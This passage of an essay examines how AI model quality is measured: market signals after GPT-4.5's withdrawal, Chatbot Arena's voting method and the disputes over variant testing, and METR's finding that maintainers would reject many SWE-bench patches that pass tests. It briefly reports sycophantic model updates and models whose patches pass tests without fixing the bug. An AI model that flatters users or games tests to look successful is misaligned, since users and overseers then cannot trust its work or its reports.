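OpenAI had said at launch that it might not keep such a large model in the API. Altman then reported that users were sending unusually passionate emails asking the company never to stop offering it. In April, OpenAI announced that it would turn GPT-4.5 off in the API on July 14, 2025, and recommended a new model, GPT-4.1. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it explained that the new model was similar or better on many key capabilities, and much cheaper and faster. A spokesperson added, according to Techzine, that OpenAI wanted to prioritize building future models.

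OpenAI's own scores show that GPT-4.1 was not simply the better model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 48.1% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 49.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 69.5% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid freelance coding) | 37.3% | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 43.8% | 38.3% | 39.9% |
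| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 54.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.5 did best of the eight models that OpenAI listed on the hard instruction-following test, which the company had built from developers' real uses and complaints. (o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified had been 61.0% in February. The earlier figure was a best internal result.)

GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million tokens of output, and GPT-4.1 cost $8. A novelist who asks for 20 drafts of 1,000 tokens a day would pay $3 with GPT-4.5 and 16 cents with GPT-4.1, and might gladly pay the difference for slightly better prose. A company that sends a million replies of the same length each month would pay $150,000 instead of $8,000. The company would choose GPT-4.1 even if both customers agreed that GPT-4.5 writes better.

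Some customers wanted to keep GPT-4.5. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one developer called it "far far better" and offered to pay more. After GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT in August 2025, another user complained in the same thread that GPT-5 was no substitute for GPT-4.5 as a writing tool. OpenAI promised to carry GPT-4.5's creativity, humor and nuance into later models, which suggests that the company believed the praise. It withdrew the model to free computing power for other uses.

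### Usage and retention

It would be a mistake to judge GPT-4.5's writing by the model's withdrawal, but people often judge models by market signals, such as whether they gain users, keep them or earn a lot of money. A model that does these things may well be good, but each signal also depends on things other than quality.

Price has a large effect on usage. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In the week of October 5 to 11, 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 41 trillion, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth with 5 trillion. Selland (2026) collected about six weeks of OpenRouter data for *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* and found that roughly 80% of the volume went to models that cost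 under $1 per million input tokens, while 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

An analyst quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took the October ranking as an endorsement of the Chinese models' capabilities, stability and value for money. He noted that DeepSeek had recently raised its prices. Growth after a price rise is better evidence of quality than growth after a price cut. But the article mentions the rise only for DeepSeek's flagship models, and the top-ranked model was from its Flash line.

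Token counts also give heavy users a lot of weight. Walker reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that software agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task) overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter in February 2026. An agent that repeatedly rereads the same files can outweigh thousands of people who each ask one question. A model that needs many words to finish a job will also rank above one that needs few.

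Usage also depends on distribution. GPT-4.5 reached ChatGPT's Pro subscribers before Plus subscribers because OpenAI had run out of GPUs, so low usage in its first week would have reflected a shortage of chips. People also tend to use a product's default model, so when a chatbot or coding tool switches to a new default, the new model's usage rises even if no user has compared it with the old one.

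Retention, the share of users who stay, seems closer to a judgment of quality because the users have tried the model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* explains that switching often takes little more than a change of settings, so the users who stay have probably found something they like. Vercel, a software company that runs a service similar to OpenRouter, reported in November 2026 that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. But the users who leave may have no complaint about the old model, since developers release new ones so often.

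Sina's *人们用AI在做什么？* (2026) summarizes a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of more than 100 trillion tokens of usage. The study describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which the first model to handle a difficult task well keeps many of the users who adopted it then. Those users may stay because no other model can do the task, which would be a strong sign of quality. They may also stay because they have built prompts and software around the model, and switching to a slightly better one isn't worth the trouble.

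Companies can also stay with a product because of how they buy AI. According to Walker, most still pick a vendor, sometimes with an annual commitment, and review the choice at set intervals, as they do with other software. A company in mid-contract will look like a loyal customer even if its staff would prefer something else. For consumer products, habit and emotional attachment matter too, and so does flattery, as with the GPT-4o update.

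### Price and revenue

A price can show how much a model is worth to its buyers, but a list price alone is only what the seller asks. GPT-4.5's price mostly reflected how expensive it was to run. Prices can also fall while models get better. Walker calculates that the average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, while competition increased and much routine work moved to cheaper models.

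Revenue combines price and usage, so it corrects for some of the distortion in token counts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26% of the spending. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reports that they had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending on Vercel in September 2026. These shares imply that an average token from a closed model cost about four times as much as one from an open-weight model on OpenRouter, and about eight times as much on Vercel. Buyers evidently think closed models are worth the extra money for some of their work.

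The ranking of models depends on which signal one uses. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's token count in October 2026. Vercel has different customers from OpenRouter, but even within Vercel, the top model that month depended on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of spending, at just over 14%, while the largest share of paying teams used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model when it appeared in June 2026, is the best recent test of what buyers will pay. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as anything the company had sold before. On July 24, Anthropic released Opus 5 at half those prices and presented it as close to Fable 5 in ability. Sečkár's *Lacnejší model Anthropicu predbehol jeho vlajkovú loď* cites data from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for more than 70,000 American firms. Within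 a month, these firms were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that prices had reached the upper limit of what firms would pay for AI. His conclusion is plausible because the same company sold both models, so loyalty to a vendor can't explain the move. But Ramp's figures for individual models come from a rather technical group of customers and leave out the large corporations most likely to pay a premium for long, difficult tasks. Price may also not have been the only reason. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some users disliked Anthropic's guardrails on Fable 5.

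In October 2026, The Information reported a wider change in *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Mint similarly reported that businesses had realized, as their costs rose, that they didn't always need the most advanced model. Whether they need it depends on the tasks as much as the models. If two models both sort a company's invoices without errors, the company has no reason to pay more for the better one, and its spending won't show that one is better at other work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, so they test models only in fields where further improvement would be valuable, such as chip design and biology.

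In late November, they judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. In December, Neon helped Google pass Anthropic in daily spending on OpenRouter for the first time that year, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*. Neon matched Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents at about half the cost per task. One analysis of 14 days of use found that Neon was about 30% faster at editing code, but that Opus 5.5 checked and tested its work more carefully. The analysts used Neon to plan a project and Opus to finish it. The two verdicts on Neon are compatible, since a model can be the best value for much of the work even if another model is better.

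### The case for trusting buyers

Despite these faults, market signals have an advantage over benchmarks because companies lose money when they buy a bad model, so they have good reason to find out whether it works. They can also test it on their own tasks. Thomson Reuters tried GPT-4.1 on legal work that involved several long documents at once. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, tested it on an internal benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with how often code changes are accepted on first review. Model developers can't easily train on tests like these because they have never seen them.

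When thousands of companies choose this way, their spending reflects a huge number of private evaluations. It can also reflect qualities that nobody has named, since a buyer who notices that one model causes less trouble can switch without explaining why. In March 2026, Zvi wrote in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* that benchmarks had never been less useful for choosing among the top models, and advised readers to try the leading two on all their questions for a while. Spending data would capture the results of many such trials.

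This argument is strongest when the buyer sees the consequences. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant and fixes its mistakes will learn fairly quickly whether it is any good, but a hospital that buys a system to write to patients may never hear that a letter frightened someone. Reiter's complaint was about this kind of harm, which market signals could miss for the same reason benchmarks do. Buyers may also test less than the argument assumes, or test badly. A software firm that counts output, for instance, may overestimate what a tool has done for it.

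Even careful buyers choose the best value for their money, which may not be the best model. To learn which model is better, one would compare models with similar prices, speed and availability, or see what people choose when someone else pays. GPT-4.5 never had such a test. OpenAI published no usage or retention figures when it announced the withdrawal, and because GPT-4.5 cost so much more than GPT-4.1, it could have written better and still had a very small market share.

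### Who can judge prose

Karpathy's voters may not have been good judges of writing. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought that many people weren't, and that this made it difficult to rank models by prose quality. This argument could easily become an excuse for ignoring any vote one dislikes. It would be more convincing if trained writers, judging blind, differed consistently from other readers.

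Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers with graduate training in creative writing imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 159 readers, some with the same kind of training, compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who wrote them.

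When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for choosing the AI text was 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 on writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers gave mixed results on the same texts, so a public vote could have missed what the trained readers objected to.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The expert readers now preferred the AI text, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The experts evidently had no fixed objection to machine-written prose. However, they might have recognized the earlier, prompted texts as AI by their clichés and marked them down for that reason. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted texts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Because clichés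 are also a fault in any writing, it is hard to tell whether the experts were responding to the quality of the prompted texts or to the fact that AI wrote them.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five sets of human preferences about writing into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. Most of the language models tested, including some that excel at reasoning, barely did better than chance at predicting which text people had preferred. A model that reasons well can therefore still be a poor substitute for a trained reader in judging writing.

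A model trained for the purpose did much better, agreeing with 74% of the judgments in the benchmark. The researchers trained it on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, assuming that the edited versions were better than the originals. They then had it choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when it had scored them at least a point or so higher. Prose can therefore be partly tested, although a developer who trained a model to score well on the test would run into Goodhart's law again.

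These studies make Karpathy's poll harder to interpret, but they don't support the praise for GPT-4.5. Most of the people who admired its writing were programmers, investors and other enthusiasts, with no more claim to expertise in prose than the voters who disagreed with them. A few dozen trained writers could have tested the claim in February 2025 by comparing GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o blind on many prompts.

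## Chatbot Arena: public votes as a measure of quality

Karpathy's poll on GPT-4.5 covered five prompts. Chatbot Arena runs the same kind of blind comparison on a much larger scale, with prompts that its users write. GPT-4.5 did better there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, reports that GPT-4.5 reached the top of the ranking on March 4, 2025, the same day as xAI's Grok-3.

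Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 and two years later turned it into a company, LMArena, now called Arena. By August 2026, its main list ranked 394 models on text using more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers. Voters therefore can't favor a model for its reputation, as people who praised GPT-4.5 could. Chatbot Arena also has no answer key that could leak.

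The founders had concluded in 2023 that existing benchmarks didn't adequately measure whether people found a chatbot useful. ZDNet Korea reports that one of them, Ion Stoica, asked experts to grade answers, but almost all refused for lack of time. The team also considered LLM judges, but these favored long answers and did poorly at mathematics. The team therefore asked the public to judge the answers. Another founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that people don't need a doctorate to have a valuable opinion.

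### From votes to scores

The share of votes that a model wins is a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A computer then finds the values for each model's strength that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share.

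The Arena converts strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If two models have scores *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)).

In the week of October 12 to 18, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the text list with 1525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1507, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The 18-point gap gives Argon a 53% chance of winning a vote between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)) is about 0.53. The model in 30th place had 1476 points and would beat the leader in 43% of votes. Only ten points separated third place from tenth, and each of those scores had a margin of error of 3 to 6 points.

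Asking people to compare answers, rather than rate them one at a time, makes the results less sensitive to rising standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters became harder to please over that period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and in the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But voters didn't change their minds about which model was better, as the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

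Chen and colleagues found the same rise when they followed individual voters, identified only by network address. They had no access to the prompts themselves, but the rise remained when they controlled for language, content and difficulty. Practitioners who complain that an assistant has got worse may therefore be noticing a change in their own standards. Their judgments that one model is better than another are more reliable.

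### Llama 4

A high rank soon became worth advertising. In May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as first on every Arena list. By then, first place had begun to change hands suspiciously quickly. Google took it on November 14, 2024, OpenAI on November 20, and Google again the next day with another version of Gemini.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 in the Arena, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that earned this score, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the version people could download. After the Arena tested the public version, press reports put it in 32nd place.

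In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customized for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged. According to Surge AI, when someone asked the model what time it was, it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

Voters may well have liked these answers, but a developer who chose Maverick for its second place would have got a different model from the one that was ranked. This was a case of adversarial Goodhart that required only one special version.

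### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tested many other versions. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected Arena battles and looked for unnamed, unreleased models. They attributed 27 to Meta and 10 to Google by asking each model who had made it, which is an imperfect method. Developers could test these variants privately, see the scores and release only the one they liked best.

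Publishing only the best score from several variants would raise a developer's expected score even if all the variants were equally good. Suppose two identical models have a true score of 1400, and chance in the voting makes each measured score 10 points too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A developer who submits one model has an expected score of 1400. A developer who submits both and publishes the higher score gets 1410 unless both scores are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is then ¾ × 1410 + ¼ × 1390, or 1405.

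The gain grows with the number of variants. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 identical models will on average score 15 points too high, and the best of 27 will score 20 points too high. In October 2026, 21 points separated third place on the text list from 22nd. The whole gain here is luck because the models are identical, whereas the winner in the earlier example of a developer choosing among 20 versions was better than average.

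Singh and colleagues tested this. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organizers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

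Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting that random error.

Arena's objection to the claimed size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Using real Arena data, it estimated a gain of 11 points for the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. This estimate looks right, since the margins of error on the October 2026 list imply a gain of about 12 points.

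The gain from luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If a model starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and then receives 27,000 more, the excess falls to about one point. By then, though, reporters and customers may have seen the launch-day rank.

A larger gain requires variants that differ from one another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, treats such a gain as legitimate because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. That is fair if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best one. But the winner may only be the most long-winded or, as may have happened in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, the most flattering, and collecting more votes would not correct its score.

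### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

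Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a rival model of similar size, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

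All three scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers took this as a sign that Arena data teaches a model to do well in the Arena without making it better in general. But practice with chat prompts would teach a model few new facts, so similar MMLU scores are weak evidence for this. A better test would have used other people's everyday requests.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in the Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched the Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%), though that match might not hold for models trained on Arena data. Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under rules public since March 2024, and that large companies submitted more because they made more models. It showed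 the best models more often to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues had found no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of battles. Arena put it at 40.9% and accused the critics of putting it at 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. In the published audit, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and open-weight models for another 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

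The audit's last criticism concerns retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on earlier prompts, but the mix of prompts has since changed. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was excellent at Russian but left the Arena early would get little credit for that skill. In a simulation with four models and changing tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

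### What voters reward

Even if every developer submitted one model and tested nothing in private, the ranking would depend on what voters like. Some voters will read both answers carefully and others will only glance at them. Whether this affects the ranking depends on how the second group votes.

Suppose model A gives better answers and model B gives longer ones. Careful readers make up 30% of voters and choose A 70% of the time. If the others choose at random, A wins 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%, or 56% of the votes, and correctly ranks first. If the others choose the longer answer 60% of the time, A's share falls to 49% and B ranks first. Collecting more votes would then reduce the statistical uncertainty in the ranking without correcting the order.

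The Arena tries to correct for this with style control, which LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced in August 2024. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln π_A − ln π_B + γ × (style of A − style of B),

where P is the probability that A wins. The original version measured length and counted headers, bold passages and list items, each with its own γ. Because a model writes more on some prompts than on others, the same two models meet with different gaps in length. If A wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length. The corrected ranking estimates who would win if both answers had the same style.

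Length had by far the largest effect. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. This fits the suspicion that small models had gained votes through presentation, but doesn't prove it, because a longer answer may contain more useful content, and the correction removes credit for that too.

Style control also can't correct for traits it doesn't measure, such as flattery or confidence in a false claim, which need not change an answer's length or number of headers. Arena voters, like the ChatGPT users who rated GPT-4o, judge answers to their own prompts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a skeptical paper, concludes that such rankings measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries".

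Surge AI makes the harshest version of this criticism. Its staff checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that treated a round 9-inch cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, they preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it competes with the Arena and gains if customers lose faith in public votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the result or how it counted ties. Careful people often disagree when two answers are almost equally good, and many such disagreements can leave a ranking unchanged, as in the example where most voters choose at random. Surge's two cases are more worrying than its percentage because in both the winning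 answer was factually wrong, but two cases don't show how often that happens. Surge also claims that voters spend two seconds on each decision, but gives no evidence.

### Changes since 2025

Under the rules that Arena (2026) published in April, developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to ban withdrawals and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The site has done neither, but it now labels the score of a model tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

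Two other rules have changed since LMArena (2025) published its rules in September 2025. At that time, the site showed higher-scoring public models more often. Now all public models usually have the same chance of being shown, though new and leading ones may still appear more often. A developer can also now have a model ranked up to two weeks before its release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, as with Llama 4, the Arena removes the model from the list until it has tested the released version.

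The Arena has also become a business. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. Like Surge, it has a commercial interest in this argument, and it ranks models made by some of its customers.

The Arena has continued to find and correct biases in its votes. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats in which it had replaced the user's chosen model with two anonymous ones. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The Arena now corrects for both biases as it does for style. It has also added a factuality score, based on checking an answer's claims separately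 from the vote, which addresses part of Surge's criticism.

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't require users to vote. Since July 2026, AutoEvals has ranked models using the predictions of reward models built from past Arena votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. The reward models are fast, but they will have learned the voters' biases along with their judgment. Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks software agents by what happens during real work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. One of its first measures rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the measure in September for this reason.

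The public vote still separates models well on some kinds of work. On the October 2026 web development list, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1813 points and the model in 19th place had 1629, according to ITHome. That model would beat the leader in only 26% of votes, whereas the model in 30th place on the text list would beat that list's leader in 43%. One likely reason is that voters can open a website and see whether the buttons work, though they would find it harder to judge the quality of the code behind it.

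## SWE-bench Verified: code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified scores have been standard in model announcements since 2024. The benchmark grades each repair by automatically running it against a set of tests, and nobody reads the code. Arena voters similarly judge websites without reading their code. In a real open-source project, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it or sends it back.

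A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified may not be able to resolve 60% of the problems that users report to projects like those in the benchmark. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

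### How hidden tests grade a patch

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer later resolved with a pull request. A model receives the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of edits to that code.

One issue comes from sympy, a mathematics library, and concerns a function that solves equations of the form *xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*). When *p* divides *a*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, so one might check that the function now includes zero. "Pass-to-pass" tests already passed before the fix and show whether the patch has broken something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The model has no access to the tests,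 many of which the original developer wrote for their own solution, known as the gold patch.

Most of the problems are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Nearly half of all the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

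Tests like these check what code does on particular inputs, so a patch that copies 40 lines from another file can pass as easily as one that calls the function already containing them. But the next person to find a bug in those lines will have to fix it in two places.

### METR's study of maintainers' decisions

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

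The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving a main reason. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't say which, though a patch's style may sometimes have revealed whether a person wrote it. The projects' automatic checks, which would run in an ordinary review, couldn't run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Nobody had asked the models to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the models' patches easier to accept.

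The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the others were near misses, and on average the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. A single maintainer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad.

To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores need no correction because every gold patch passes the tests.

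The division assumes that the human patches are all good, that maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches, and that they never accept a bad one. The last assumption favors the models. If maintainers mistakenly accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, of the model's patches were good, rather than 50%. The adjustment may also put the models at a disadvantage, because a maintainer who recognized an old human patch might have accepted it for that reason, which would raise the baseline and lower every model's adjusted score.

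METR's figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after adjustment. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. Adjusted acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). The size of this gap and the difference in how fast the two measures rose both varied with the analysis.

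| Analysis | Automated score minus acceptance (points) | Difference in improvement (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without dividing by 68% | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but it is less precise than its standard error suggests because METR's margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so its size may partly reflect that person's standards.

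There is much weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance is improving more slowly than the automated score, and we can't tell from the study whether the gap is widening. The difference of 9.6 points a year is less than twice its standard error. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model of the five that had not led the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, a result compatible with no difference or with a large one in either direction. In scikit-learn, acceptance seemed to rise faster than the score.

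METR also converted both measures into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. Both numbers are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. METR considers the large difference between them reliable, but not the trend over time.

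### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests because the code was poor (for example, it ignored the project's conventions), because it broke other code, or because it didn't fix the reported problem. A patch that doesn't fix the problem also fails the benchmark's own standard, so some of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted comes from tests that checked too little.

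The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model in ways that neither test results nor acceptance alone would have shown. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but the number of patches that passed the tests grew from 51 to 60, and many that would previously have failed now had nothing worse than poor code quality. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

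GPT-5 produced 61 patches that passed the tests, nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. At least on these three projects, a programmer could reasonably have found GPT-5's code harder to work with than they expected from its test score.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half of the solutions that passed would never get merged. METR's claim is narrower, because each model had one attempt and no chance to revise. Human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments, and the human patches in the baseline were the finished versions. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones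 may do better.

Someone deciding how much work to give a model needs to know whether its patches will need small corrections or rewriting. To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches over minor problems, METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

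METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, estimated how long the corrections take. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which METR had also used in its trial of developers' speed. Its solutions passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They estimated a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task from scratch, so even a solution that passed left about a third of the work.

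Only 4 of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faulty documentation. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were mergeable, METR would have found none in a sample of four about 6% of the time. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew they were reading a model's work. The 2026 study corrected both weaknesses but used much easier tasks. Its human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

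### Faulty tests and leaked answers

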